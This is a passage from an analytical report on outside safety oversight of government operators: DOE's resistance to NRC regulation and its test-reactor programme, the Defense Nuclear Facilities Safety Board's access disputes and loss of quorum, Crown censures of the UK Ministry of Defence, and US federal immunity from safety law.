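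DOE again concluded that the costs would exceed the benefits, according to *External Regulation Savings in Safety and Health Activities at DOE Science Laboratories*, a 2003 GAO report.

### Why the proposals failed

The cost of bringing old sites under NRC rules is a good reason for the delay at the weapons plants. Dicus told her fellow commissioners in March 1999 that many DOE facilities were less safe than the NRC would like and that making them comply would be very costly. But cost does not explain why DOE refused to give up oversight of Berkeley, which the NRC could have licensed immediately.

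Double regulation explains more of DOE's cost estimates. Berkeley's radiation safety officer already took direction from three separate parts of DOE. McGaffigan thought NRC inspections would be cheap if they replaced this supervision, but that adding them to it would produce "the worst of all worlds". The change would therefore have saved money only if DOE gave up staff and authority, and DOE's estimates assumed it would keep both.

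DOE could easily reverse itself when secretaries changed, because O'Leary's promise of outside regulation never became law. But these changes were probably not the main cause of the reversal, since DOE also resisted outside regulation in 2002, under a different president and a secretary from the other party. The department's interest in keeping control seems to have persisted through these changes.

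Congress did not push consistently for outside regulation either. The House Science Committee supported it. The committees that controlled DOE's budget encouraged it in 1997, but a year later they called the Berkeley pilot "completely inadequate" because it had left out OSHA and the state. They also told DOE not to run simulations at weapons sites. The Senate Armed Services Committee had wanted the energy secretary to keep responsibility for defence nuclear safety, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board agreed, warning that an outside regulator could delay defence work. The NRC did not campaign for the job. Its budget was at a record low, adjusted for inflation, and it feared that DOE's sites would distract it from civilian reactors.

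The lack of a recent disaster may also have mattered, though this is harder to test. The Nimrod fire prompted Britain to set up the MAA, but DOE's worst failures were mostly slow contamination, much of which EPA and the states had begun to regulate after a 1984 lawsuit. Even the federal raid on the Rocky Flats weapons plant in 1989 concerned suspected environmental crimes. By the time of the pilots, Jackson had to ask her own staff what the NRC could add if DOE was already operating safely. Paperiello answered that it would add a clear process, openness and public confidence. These benefits are real but hard to weigh against a cost in dollars.

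### DOE as the regulator of private reactors

In the 1990s reformers wanted to move DOE facilities to NRC oversight. Since 2025 the government has instead moved some reactors from NRC to DOE oversight. In May 2025 President Trump ordered DOE to approve at least three privately built test reactors, with the goal of having them critical (able to sustain a chain reaction) by 4 July 2026. DOE set up the Reactor Pilot Program and chose 11 projects from ten companies.

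DOE relies on its power under the Atomic Energy Act to authorise reactors for research, development and demonstration. It had previously used this power for a handful of reactors on government land. Companies in the programme can build elsewhere, but they still need an NRC licence to operate commercially. In *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the nuclear industry, calls the arrangement "legally dubious". He thinks DOE labels the reactors as tests to avoid the NRC.

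Private companies own these reactors, so DOE is not regulating itself quite as it does at a weapons plant. But it must judge whether the reactors are safe while working to get them built by a deadline, which is closer to the conflict of interest that led Congress to split the Atomic Energy Commission. A DOE lawyer told the companies that officials would do whatever was needed to keep the government from stopping them. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, was a director of Oklo, one of the companies, until he took office. In 2022 the NRC rejected Oklo's application for a power reactor because of gaps in its accident analysis, and DOE later accepted a test version of that design into the programme.

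### The rewritten directives

DOE also rewrote its safety orders for the programme and gave them to the companies without publishing them. Brumfiel (2026) revealed this on 28 January in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, a report for NPR, the American public radio network. He had obtained more than a dozen of the new orders, which were about a third as long as the old ones, a cut of over 750 pages. DOE had condensed seven security directives totalling more than 500 pages into one of 23 pages. It had also replaced a prohibition on most radioactive discharges into public sewers with guidance that companies should avoid them.

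DOE removed the rule that operators must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. It also dropped the requirement to make a named engineer responsible for each critical safety system. Both requirements were in DOE orders, not regulations, so DOE could change them without consulting the public. It had to publish a separate proposal to relax some worker safety rules because those rules are federal regulations.

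DOE said it had shared early copies with the companies as part of an "iterative effort" to speed up reviews while maintaining safety standards, but the copies Brumfiel saw were marked "Approved", not as drafts. The department published the orders after his report. It said they modernised the process without lowering standards (NPR, *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public*, 2026). Wright had also approved ending the rule on radiation doses, partly because of its cost and partly to match the available scientific evidence.

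Supporters have some good arguments for the programme itself. DOE's laboratories have decades of experience with experimental reactors, and companies need to build prototypes before they can sell a design. Small reactors also contain less radioactive material, which limits how severe an accident could be. Some critics accept parts of the case for simpler rules. Kathryn Huff, who ran DOE's nuclear energy office under President Biden, told Brumfiel that the rule on doses deserved another look because people had often applied it too strictly.

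Huff and Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman whom Trump had dismissed, objected more to the secrecy. Hanson also doubted that shorter orders would save much time, since the detailed ones had told contractors how to comply. Lyman thought the new security rules let companies "write their own ticket". About 30 DOE experts and a dozen borrowed from the NRC review the designs. Each company also has a "Concierge Team" to move its application along, and the team's members report directly to the energy secretary. Brumfiel noted that this could let senior officials press the reviewers to hurry, though he did not report a case in which they had.

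### The programme in late 2026

DOE met the deadline. Antares Nuclear's reactor in Idaho was the first in the programme to become critical, in June, and Aalo Atomics' was the fourth to do so under DOE's authority, on 4 July (Patel, 2026, *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*). Huff had said that research reactors typically take at least two years to build. But DOE described the Antares test as "zero-power", and Aalo's was too. A reactor at zero power produces almost no heat, so these tests provide little evidence of how well it would cool itself in an accident.

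Oklo's test reactor in Texas, which is not at a national laboratory, became critical in August. By 12 November DOE had cleared it for unrestricted operation, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026). In the article, a DOE official said the programme had changed the industry's expectations about speed "while upholding best-in-class safety standards". A few months is far too short a period of operation to test the claim about safety.

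DOE's reviews may eventually matter more for commercial reactors than for the prototypes. On 22 October the NRC adopted a rule that lets companies use data and analyses from DOE's test programmes when they apply for commercial licences (Patel 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). The NRC is still supposed to judge each design independently. In 2025 it said that if DOE's analysis was sound, it would "build on that work, not repeat it". Macfarlane thinks the NRC must do its own analysis anyway, because a mistake DOE makes in a hurried review could otherwise spread to dozens or hundreds of reactors.

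## An outside board that can advise but not order

While reformers were trying to put DOE's nuclear sites under the NRC, the weapons plants already had one outside overseer, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). The board can inspect the plants, question their managers and publish recommendations, but it cannot license a plant, fine a contractor or stop work. In 1998 it argued that nobody else should have those powers over the plants either, and it had a good record to support its case. Since then DOE has twice restricted the board's access, and four of the board's five seats have become vacant.

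### What Congress chose

In the late 1980s, after Chernobyl had drawn attention to DOE's reactors, Congress considered several bills to improve safety at the weapons plants. DNFSB's *Role of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (1998) recounts how Senator Sam Nunn's Armed Services Committee proposed a board of independent advisers whose advice the energy secretary could decline. The committee thought DOE had managed safety well. It quoted a National Academy of Sciences finding that the contractors running DOE's production reactors had a record on workdays lost to injury at least ten times better than American industry's. But most lost workdays result from ordinary accidents such as falls, so they are a poor guide to the risk of a reactor accident.

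Congress passed a compromise in September 1988, and the board was set up the next year. Under the statute, reprinted in DNFSB (2023), the president appoints five experts in nuclear safety with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. In an earlier reprint, DNFSB (2016), the board's mission is to advise the energy secretary "as operator and regulator" of the plants, so the board supplemented self-regulation rather than replacing it.

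The board can hold public hearings, subpoena witnesses and require DOE to report on a safety problem. According to DNFSB's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026), the board had the equivalent of 112 full-time staff in the 2025 fiscal year and a budget of $42.6 million. Its staff was a small fraction of the extra staff the NRC had expected to need to regulate all of DOE.

Congress excluded naval reactors, the transport of nuclear weapons, and the safety of the weapons themselves from the board's oversight. The U.S. Code still gives the board access to any weapons information it needs for its work.

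### From draft to repair

The board's main power is to issue formal recommendations, and *Board recommendations* (2023), a section of the U.S. Code, sets the timetable for them. The board first sends the secretary a draft and allows 30 days for comments. It then issues the final version and, unless the contents are classified, publishes it and invites the public to comment. The secretary has 45 days from publication to accept or reject each part and must publish the answer. The board can extend that deadline by up to 45 days.

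If the secretary rejects anything in a recommendation, the board must reaffirm or revise it. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and send them to six committees of Congress. The board has no further power to make the secretary accept the recommendation.

If the secretary accepts a recommendation, DOE has 90 days to write an implementation plan and normally another year to carry it out. At that pace, DOE would finish a repair about 17 months after receiving the draft recommendation. A secretary who needs longer must tell Congress why. Even after accepting, the secretary can decide that the work is unaffordable or would prevent DOE from meeting the year's requirements for nuclear weapons, but must report this to the president and Congress.

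When the board finds an imminent or severe threat, it sends its recommendation to the president and the energy secretary at the same time and informs the defence secretary. The energy secretary advises the president, who decides and must promptly give Congress the reasons. Unlike the board, the president can order a plant to stop work, but the statute sets no deadline for the decision.

Recommendation 2019-1 shows that the ordinary procedure can take years. It concerned uncontrolled hazards at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble, refurbish and dismantle nuclear weapons. In response, DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) replaced ceilings to make debris less likely to fall on a nuclear explosive and set it off, and added controls to prevent accidental detonations. The board closed the recommendation in January 2025, more than five years after issuing it, and noted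 that some problems with work on the B61 bomb remained. A regulator with the power to close the building might have got the ceilings replaced sooner, but it would have had to halt work that the government wanted done.

The board can also get results with an ordinary letter. Its staff found cast-iron pipe fittings, which can break in an earthquake, in new fire-suppression systems at Pantex. In April 2024 the board advised DOE to warn its other sites, and DOE did so in January 2025. When the board then asked about other projects, NNSA found the same fittings in the design for a plutonium plant at Savannah River. The contractors removed them from the design before any were installed. This account comes from the board's own budget request, where it would naturally choose its successes, but it shows that advice can work when the operator is willing to listen.

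### The board's case against a regulator

In November 1997 Congress ordered the board to report on its own future if an outside regulator took over the defence sites. The board replied a year later that Congress had made the right choice in 1988.

The board's main concern was delay. Licensing takes time, and the board feared that opponents could use court challenges to block new plants almost indefinitely, along with upgrades that would make old plants safer. The secretaries of defence and energy had warned that significant delays to the weapons programme could lead others to doubt the American nuclear deterrent.

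The board also expected higher costs. A DOE working group had estimated that full NRC regulation would cost about three times as much each year as dividing oversight between the NRC and the board. The board thought DOE would earn public trust by working safely and openly, and that another layer of government would add little to that trust.

In nine years the board had issued 38 sets of recommendations, containing 174 items, and no energy secretary had rejected any of them. This record, the board's strongest evidence, is impressive but hard to interpret. A board that cannot compel anyone may prefer to recommend what the secretary is likely to accept, and accepting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out.

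The board had an interest in the outcome, since the working group's plan for full NRC regulation would have abolished it after ten years. But DOE's advisory committee had suggested making the board itself the regulator as another option. The board opposed outside regulation of the defence sites in any form, so self-interest does not fully explain its view.

The run of acceptances later ended when DOE rejected Recommendation 2019-2, on the safety of the tritium facilities at Savannah River. The board was worried about the radiation doses that nearby workers could receive in a severe accident, such as a fire started by an earthquake. In October 2023 it instead required an annual progress report from DOE, and in April 2026 DOE missed the deadline for that report.

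### Order 140.1 and the answer from Congress

In May 2018 DOE issued Order 140.1, which replaced its rules for dealing with the board. Defense Daily reported that the order would sharply limit the board's access to contractors. Under the order, DOE would decide what information the board needed and could withhold drafts and internal deliberations. DOE officials assured the board at a hearing that they meant to preserve its access, but the board was not convinced.

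Congress sided with the board in December 2019. It required the secretary to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" instead of "ready access", regardless of the hazard category DOE had assigned to a facility. It also limited the secretary's power to refuse the board's staff, and the board now reports to Congress twice a year on any written requests the secretary has denied. Congress barred the board from publishing information about DOE's internal deliberations, which implies that the board has a right to see that information.

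GAO later found that DOE had wrongly claimed the power to decide what access the board should have. DOE revised the order, and in February 2022 the two agencies signed a memorandum of understanding that Congress had told them to negotiate. In July 2025 the board reported no denials of access for the previous six months (DNFSB 2025). The board needed a new statute to win this dispute, and Congress passed it 19 months after DOE issued the order.

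### The second dispute over access

The problem recurred within months, when NNSA was considering whether to exempt an underground laboratory in Nevada from requirements on fire suppression and worker safety. NNSA's own experts had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable. The board's staff tried for five months to discuss it, but NNSA's leaders conditionally approved the exemption while the board was still waiting for access, according to the DNFSB report to Congress of January 2026.

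On 10 March 2026 two senior DOE officials sent the department's field office managers a memo with new instructions on dealing with the board. They told managers to withhold draft safety standards and to refer to headquarters and its lawyers any request that the managers thought might exceed the board's authority. They also reminded managers that the board was an advisory body and that they could disregard any attempt by its staff to direct operations. On 29 April the board sent the energy secretary, Chris Wright, a letter of protest with the memo attached (DNFSB 2026).

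DOE's position has some basis in law. The board has no authority over the many buildings at DOE sites that are not defence nuclear facilities. In the memo, DOE also told managers to cooperate with requests within the board's remit. But the statute requires DOE to provide whatever access "the Board considers necessary". DOE cited the exclusion of weapons safety but not the next sentence, which gives the board access to weapons information. DOE had also tried to withhold drafts in 2018, before Congress changed the law.

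In July DNFSB (2026) told Congress that its problems with access were the most significant in its history. DOE had explicitly refused eight requests in six months and left others unanswered. It had barred the board's staff from NNSA's regular safety call with its sites and from planning meetings for hazardous experiments in Nevada. It had also blacked out parts of Nevada reports, saying those parts concerned other kinds of facilities. The board could not check whether DOE had removed the right parts without seeing the full reports.

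Some of the missing information concerned serious hazards. Workers at Pantex use electrical testers on nuclear explosives, and a faulty tester could send stray electricity into a weapon. The board's staff had begun to review the testers and had asked for 33 documents. A day after the March memo's date, NNSA paused its cooperation while it considered whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction, and the board could not complete the review.

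The board also asked for Wright's memo approving the end of the rule on minimising radiation doses, but DOE did not provide it. The department was rewriting many of its safety directives, and the board could not comment on drafts it had not seen. In August DOE announced that it had revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four others. On 20 November legislators sent DOE's inspector general a letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), asking for an investigation into whether the changes weakened safety and independent oversight. Three days later, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

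The board's subpoena power may be of little help. If courts accepted the Department of Justice's "unitary executive" theory, the board could not get a judge to enforce a subpoena against DOE, so it would again have to rely on Congress.

### A board with one member

The board needs three members for a quorum. *Down to two members, DNFSB still seeking quorum* (Barber, 2024) reported that it had already fallen to two in March 2024, under President Biden. It was down to two again in January 2025. The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left that October, and *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) noted that his departure would leave Patricia Lee as the only member. Lee was still alone in August 2026, according to *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (nuclear-news, 2026), a campaigners' article that blamed administrations of both parties. The other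 four seats still appeared empty in early December.

Congress made long vacancies more likely in the same 2019 act that strengthened the board's access. Members could previously stay on after their terms ended until a successor arrived. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that the act ended this in most cases. The change prevents a president from keeping a favoured member in place indefinitely, but it also lets a president disable the board by nominating nobody.

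Without a quorum, the board can no longer issue formal recommendations. The Spokesman-Review reported in October 2025 that the board would lose this power by January, after a year below three members, and could then offer only "nonbinding advice". The secretary could always reject the board's recommendations, so the important loss is the secretary's duty to answer them in public and explain any refusal to Congress. The board has presumably also lost its emergency route to the president, because that begins with a formal finding by the board.

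The staff can still inspect plants and write reports. Before he left, Summers gave senior officials limited powers, including the power to require reports from DOE, according to a board statement quoted by Exchange Monitor. One or two members can still hold hearings. Some DOE officials have argued that they need not answer certain requests from a board without a quorum. Lee replied in her April letter that the secretary's duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members the board has.

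The board can still publicise a danger. In June 2026 a fire broke out at the Los Alamos plutonium plant in a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. The board told Congress that it was the fourth preventable fire of this kind since 2023, and most of the plant's glove boxes lacked the automatic fire suppression they were required to have (Horwath (2026), in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*). With a quorum, the board could have issued that warning as a recommendation, which Wright would have had to answer.

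Lee's term ends in October 2027, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*. Unless the president and the Senate fill a seat before then, the board may have no members.

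## Making the British state answerable in court

A court can reach a verdict without the operator's cooperation, which gives it an advantage over an advisory board like the DNFSB. British law requires government departments to keep their workers and the public safe, but no court can convict a department of breaking the main workplace safety law. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) can only issue a reprimand, which often takes years and carries no fine. In 2016 a committee of MPs proposed letting prosecutors charge the Ministry of Defence, but the ministry is still immune.

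### Duties without penalties

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees (section 2) and anyone else their work may endanger (section 3), so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 48 applies these duties to the Crown, including government departments and the armed forces. It exempts the Crown from sections 21 to 25, which let inspectors issue binding notices and deal with imminent dangers, and from sections 33 to 42, which cover offences, prosecutions and penalties. The Ministry of Defence therefore owes a soldier on a British firing range much the same duty as a factory owes a machinist, but nobody can prosecute it for breaching that duty.

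The immunity protects only the organisation, and section 48 lets prosecutors charge individual Crown servants, including soldiers. HSE promised in 1975 to charge them only where it would charge a private employee, for example for recklessly disregarding safety, and it does not prosecute individuals as substitutes for their department. To protect the safety of the state, ministers can also exempt the Crown from some of the duties, but HSE's *Applying health and safety legislation to the Ministry of Defence and cadets* describes this as rare.

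### From investigation to censure

Employers must report deaths and serious injuries at work, but the reporting rules leave out service personnel on duty. MOD has promised to report these cases anyway if poor safety management caused them, according to MOD and HSE's *General Arrangements for Inspection, Investigation and Enforcement by HSE Inspectors* (2014). After a death, the police normally lead the investigation, and HSE takes over if the police decide not to pursue manslaughter.

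An inspector who finds a continuing breach can issue a Crown improvement notice, which gives the commander at least 21 days to put it right. If the activity could cause serious injury, the inspector can issue a Crown prohibition notice, which tells the commander to stop. Neither notice is legally binding. A commander who objects can appeal to the inspector's manager and eventually to HSE's chief executive.

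The notices do have the advantage of speed. Marine Benjamin McQueen died on a diving exercise in November 2018, and HSE served two improvement notices about risk assessments in February 2019, according to Kingsley Napley's *Crown Censure for the MoD after health and safety failings* (2020). HSE can also censure a body that ignores a notice, as it did with the tax authority in 2007 over dry air and draughts in a Scottish office.

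To issue a censure, HSE needs evidence as strong as it would need for a prosecution, enough for a realistic prospect of conviction if the Crown had no immunity. HSE's *Procedures for enforcing health and safety requirements in Crown bodies*, which reproduces a Cabinet Office note of 2001, describes the procedure. HSE sends its case to the department, and a senior HSE inspector then chairs a hearing with one of the department's senior managers. The investigating inspector presents the facts, the manager responds, and HSE seeks an admission and a promise to improve. There are no witnesses. Safety representatives can observe, but members of the public normally cannot.

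The ministry and HSE have agreed to settle their differences before the censure meeting. A commander or chief executive normally receives the censure in person. A safety officer sends HSE the text of any mitigating remarks in advance, so that there are "no material disagreements at the censure meeting itself". If the ministry rejects the censure, HSE's chief executive writes to the ministry's top civil servant to seek agreement, but no judge can settle the dispute if they still disagree.

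HSE then announces the censure and adds it to a public record. The procedure is cheap and can produce a frank admission. In October 2024 the head of the Army, General Sir Roly Walker, accepted a censure in person over the death of Staff Sergeant John McKelvie, and the British Army published his unreserved apology. But HSE acts as investigator, prosecutor and chair of the hearing, and a department that believes it is innocent cannot defend itself at trial.

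### Forty-six censures

HSE's table of Crown censures since April 1999 lists 46 between May 1999 and October 2024. The Ministry of Defence and the armed services received 26. Another three went to two defence research bodies and a reserve forces and cadets association, bringing the defence total to 29, or 63%. Prison services received seven. HSE is a Crown body too, and in 2017 it accepted a censure after a hydrogen explosion burned a worker at its own laboratory (Health and Safety Matters' *HSE issued with Crown Censure over worker injury*).

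Few other departments ask so many people to do dangerous work, so the ministry's large share of censures does not show that it is the most careless. Sixteen of its 26 censures arose from training. The rest mostly concerned hazards that a private employer might also have, such as a reversing lorry, a ship's lift, asbestos in a boiler room and badly maintained spin driers.

The time between incident and censure varies widely, as these defence cases from the table show (in completed months):

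| Incident | Date | Censure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe spin driers, HMS Raleigh | May 2000 | November 2000 | 6 months |
| Diver's death, Portland Harbour | November 2018 | September 2020 | 1 year 10 months |
| Recruit's drowning, Tregantle Beach | January 2020 | July 2022 | 2 years 5 months |
| Three deaths on a march, Brecon Beacons | July 2013 | March 2016 | 2 years 8 months |
| Cadet's death in a capsized boat, South Uist | August 2007 | January 2013 | 5 years 5 months |
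| Vehicle rollover, Catterick | January 2019 | October 2024 | 5 years 8 months |
| Shooting on a night exercise, Otterburn | August 2016 | May 2024 | 7 years 8 months |
| Death in an explosives trial, Shoeburyness | August 2002 | February 2011 | 8 years 6 months |

For 22 of the ministry's 26 censures, HSE dates the incident to within a few days. The median delay between incident and censure in those cases was about two years and ten months.

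Police investigations account for some of this time. Private Conor McPherson died at Otterburn in August 2016, but HSE did not receive the case from the civilian and military police until December 2020. HSE took over the Catterick investigation into McKelvie's death in the same month (HSE's *Crown Censure issued following death of soldier*). It then needed almost four more years.

Ending Crown immunity would not necessarily make cases faster, because some cases against private companies are just as slow. A boiler house at Didcot power station collapsed in February 2016 and killed four demolition workers. Yakutina reported in *Fatal Didcot Power Station collapse leads to criminal charges* that prosecutors announced charges against two companies and five people only in December 2026. Shell was fined £560,000 in November 2025 for a release of gas and oil on a North Sea platform in May 2017,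 according to the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn. These cases may be unusually slow.

HSE has censured the ministry again since the last entry in the table. In November 2026 Walker apologised for the death of Private Jethro Watson-Pickering, who was driving a Scimitar armoured vehicle on Salisbury Plain in October 2021 when its gun hit a tree. The turret swung round and a storage bin attached to it struck his head. HSE found that the Army's risk assessments had missed this danger, according to Forces News' *Head of the British Army apologises for soldier's death during exercise*. The ministry had published its own inquiry, *Investigation into the fatal accident involving a Scimitar Fighting Vehicle* (2023), three years before the censure. The armed forces could therefore learn from the accident before HSE censured the ministry, but the family waited five years for an outside regulator's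 verdict.

### The Castlemartin explosion

On 14 June 2017 a Challenger 2 tank was firing at Castlemartin Range in Pembrokeshire when an explosion killed Corporal Darren Neilson, its commander, and Corporal Matthew Hatfield, who was loading the gun. The two other soldiers in the tank survived, one with life-changing injuries.

The gun had fired without its bolt vent axial, a part that makes an airtight seal and keeps hot gas out of the turret. Forces News' *No Similar Incidents In Nearly 20 Years, Castlemartin Soldiers' Inquest Told* reports evidence that another crew had used the tank that morning and that no rule required the new crew to recheck the barrel. Sergeant Alexander Ahtom, an Army gunnery expert, said he had never thought the gun could fire without the seal. Nobody had raised the possibility with him, and he knew of no other case since the tank entered service in 1998.

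In 2018 the coroner, Louise Hunt, concluded that the main cause was that the gun could fire with the part missing. Gas had entered the turret and set off bagged charges. Hunt also found that crews had long stowed explosive charges outside their heat-proof bins, according to Forces News' *MOD faces legal action over soldiers' deaths in Challenger 2 turret explosion*.

On 5 July, HSE Network's *MoD Censured, Contractor Prosecuted Over Fatal Tank Blast* (2026) reported HSE's own decision, announced about nine years after the explosion. HSE authorised a censure of the ministry under section 2 of the 1974 Act, and a charge against the contractor, Rheinmetall BAE Systems Land, under section 3 for failing to protect people it did not employ. According to HSE, the company was responsible for producing the safety case for the tank and its gun, while the ministry was responsible for its soldiers' safety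 and for making sure the safety case was good enough.

Neither decision is a finding of guilt. HSE still had to hold a hearing to confirm the censure, although some news reports described it as already issued. By early December 2026 there appeared to be no public report of that hearing or of a trial.

The two cases concern the same deaths and perhaps the same document, but they will follow very different procedures. If the company contests the charge, its lawyers can question witnesses in open court, and it faces a fine if convicted. The ministry faces a meeting, and the two sides will have agreed the facts beforehand. As with the Nimrod, one organisation wrote the safety case and another had to decide whether to rely on it, so a court that tries only the company may not hear how that decision was made.

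The ministry's own inquiry panel had suggested that a crew checking another part of the gun might not notice the missing seal. When questioned in public at the inquest, Ahtom told the coroner that he completely disagreed and that the panel had never interviewed him. He might have been wrong, but a censure hearing would not have revealed his objection because it has no witnesses.

### The Defence Committee's case for prosecution

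The proposal to let prosecutors charge the ministry came from the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Beyond endurance?* (2016). The committee began its inquiry because of the number of service personnel dying on training and exercises. Of the 135 who died between January 2000 and February 2016, 100 died from injuries, 25 from disease-related conditions, and ten from causes that were unknown or still undecided. The committee found no systemic failings, but thought the ministry had sometimes struck the wrong balance between realistic training and safety.

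It counted 11 Crown censures, no civilian prosecutions, and only seven military prosecutions over training since 2010. It argued that the lives of service personnel "are worth no less than those of civilians", and recommended that prosecutors be able to charge the ministry wherever HSE had issued a censure and that Parliament end the armed forces' exemptions from corporate manslaughter law.

The clearest example was the special forces selection march in the Brecon Beacons on a very hot day in July 2013. In *Crown censure is not enough to prevent MoD failings*, Stevens describes how 78 soldiers set out with packs of about 49 pounds, and two of the five checkpoints had no water. The ministry's own guidance called for a new risk assessment after a single case of heat illness. By 2.26 pm the organisers had withdrawn three soldiers with heat illness and possibly a fourth, but the march continued.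 Three reservists died. The coroner concluded that they would have survived if the organisers had stopped the march after any of these withdrawals.

Stevens was the solicitor for one of the men's fathers. She argues that the ministry has no reason to change while it cannot face trial, and asks whether a factory with 15 censures in 15 years would still be trading. Her firm represents injured service personnel, so she is not neutral, but HSE's table supports her count. It also shows that some failures recurred. HSE censured the Navy in 2004 over the safety of diver training, and two more divers died in training in 2018, though this does not show that a fine in 2004 would have saved them.

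The proposal would probably lead to few trials, since the ministry has received about one censure a year. But it could make the ministry less candid during the existing procedure. The ministry now gives HSE written explanations without the protections of a criminal interview, because it knows that a prosecution cannot follow. If a censure could lead to a trial, the ministry's lawyers would probably advise it to admit less. Parliament could reduce this problem by making HSE choose between censure and prosecution at the start.

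### The government's reply

In its response, which the House of Commons Defence Committee published in July 2016, the government argued that military training is "inherently hazardous" and that tens of thousands of people had completed it over the same period. It said the services reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable, and agreed with the committee that safety rules should not leave troops unprepared for war.

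This is a good argument against banning dangerous training, but the 1974 Act does not ban it. The Act requires only reasonably practicable precautions, the standard the government said the services already met. After the Catterick rollover, HSE said the Army could have gone ahead with the driving course if it had controlled the dangers properly. The Brecon march would have tested soldiers just as well with water at every checkpoint.

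General Sir Richard Barrons, then head of Joint Forces Command, made a stronger objection in evidence to the committee. He said that if commanders thought first about scrutiny and prosecution, "people will drop the training threshold". The Independent's *Ministry of Defence escapes prosecution over deaths on SAS march* reports that he thought new safety rules were already reducing the forces' effectiveness. Commanders may well react like this, and poor preparation could lead to later deaths in combat that nobody would trace back to a cautious training officer.

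But Crown immunity does little to protect those commanders, because prosecutors can already charge them personally. In the Brecon case, prosecutors considered charging the people who planned and ran the march, but decided against it in March 2015. HSE later blamed systemic failings in the ministry rather than any individual. Letting prosecutors charge the ministry might even take some pressure off individual officers, although the ministry's leaders could respond by adding paperwork.

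The government also pointed to existing forms of accountability, saying that the DSA's charter gave the authority "true independence" and that named duty holders answered for risks to life. These arrangements can prevent accidents, which a trial cannot. But the DSA is part of the ministry, so it is a poor substitute for a court in deciding whether the ministry broke the law.

Another common objection is that fines on a department only return public money to the Treasury. They do, but the government already accepts some circular payments. HSE can charge the ministry by the hour for work on serious breaches, although the charges stop once HSE gives formal notice of a censure. A trial would also produce public evidence and an independent verdict, whatever happened to the fine.

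British law already lets a court rule against a department without fining it. If a Crown body breaks the Working Time Regulations 1998, which limit working hours, HSE can ask the High Court to declare that the body has broken the law. Parliament could extend this procedure to safety cases. This would avoid fines that the state pays to itself and still leave the decision to a judge, though a declaration might deter a department no more than a censure does.

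### Two precedents

National Health Service (NHS) hospitals once had Crown immunity too. In 1984 food poisoning killed 19 patients at Stanley Royd, a psychiatric hospital in Wakefield, and inspectors could not prosecute the health authority over its kitchens. The National Health Service (Amendment) Act 1986 ended health authorities' immunity from food law and from health and safety law. The National Health Service and Community Care Act 1990 removed most of their remaining immunity. Courts have since fined NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, over patient deaths.

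Those fines also take public money from a public service, so Parliament has already accepted for hospitals the circularity that opponents object to for the ministry. The precedent is weaker against the military argument, because a hospital does not need to expose its staff to danger to prepare them for war. An NHS trust is also a separate legal body with its own board, whereas the Ministry of Defence is a central department under a minister.

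The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 comes closer to the ministry's situation. An organisation commits the offence if it causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and the way its senior managers ran it was a substantial part of that breach. The Act expressly removes Crown immunity and lists the Ministry of Defence among the departments that prosecutors can charge. The penalty is an unlimited fine, so Parliament accepted circular fines for central government here as well.

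But the Act exempts much of what the armed forces do. The exemption covers operations in which troops face attack or violent resistance, preparation and direct support for those operations, hazardous training that the forces consider necessary for them, and everything the special forces do. Prosecutors therefore could not charge the ministry with corporate manslaughter over the Brecon march.

Humphrey Morrison, the ministry's head of legislation, told the committee that the exemption for special forces kept their activities from public scrutiny in the criminal courts. Stevens replied that a trial of the individual commanders would have exposed the same activities. Her point is strong, because courts would need a way to protect secrets in either case.

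Under the two Acts, if a lorry kills a worker at an army depot, prosecutors can in principle charge the ministry with corporate manslaughter, which requires proof of a gross breach and of failings by senior managers, but not with the lesser offence of failing to take reasonably practicable precautions, which is much easier to prove. The military arguments for immunity hardly apply to such a case, or to most of the ten censures that did not arise from training. Parliament could first end the ministry's immunity for ordinary workplace hazards, much as it did for hospitals, and address the harder question of training later.

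## How far American federal agencies are bound by safety and environmental law

American federal agencies start with an immunity much like the British Crown's, but Congress has given up more of it than Parliament has. A state government can fine an Army base for mishandling hazardous waste, but not for having polluted a river. That difference was the unplanned result of a long argument between Congress, which kept trying to make agencies obey environmental law, and the Supreme Court, which kept finding that Congress had not waived the immunity clearly enough.

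### What counts as consent

Besides sovereign immunity, a second principle protects federal sites from state regulation. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and the Supreme Court inferred from this in 1819 that states may not control federal operations unless Congress lets them.

Courts require any waiver of federal immunity to be unmistakable. If a clause has two plausible meanings, they choose the one that gives up less immunity. The rule protects federal work and public money from careless drafting, but legislators who want an agency to face the same law as a company have to foresee every tool a regulator might use and mention each one.

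### Safety at work

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 excludes the United States from its definition of an employer, so the ordinary citations and fines do not apply to federal departments. Section 19 instead makes the head of each agency responsible for an "effective and comprehensive" safety programme, consistent with the standards for private employers.

President Carter's Executive Order 12196 of 1980 requires federal agencies to comply with OSHA's standards and let its inspectors in. An inspector who finds a hazard issues a notice that resembles a citation, with a deadline for fixing the problem but no penalty. A private employer who disagrees can appeal to an independent commission, while a federal agency has to argue its case with OSHA's own officials. This is close to the British system of Crown notices, except that much of the American system rests on an order that a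 president could change without Congress's approval.

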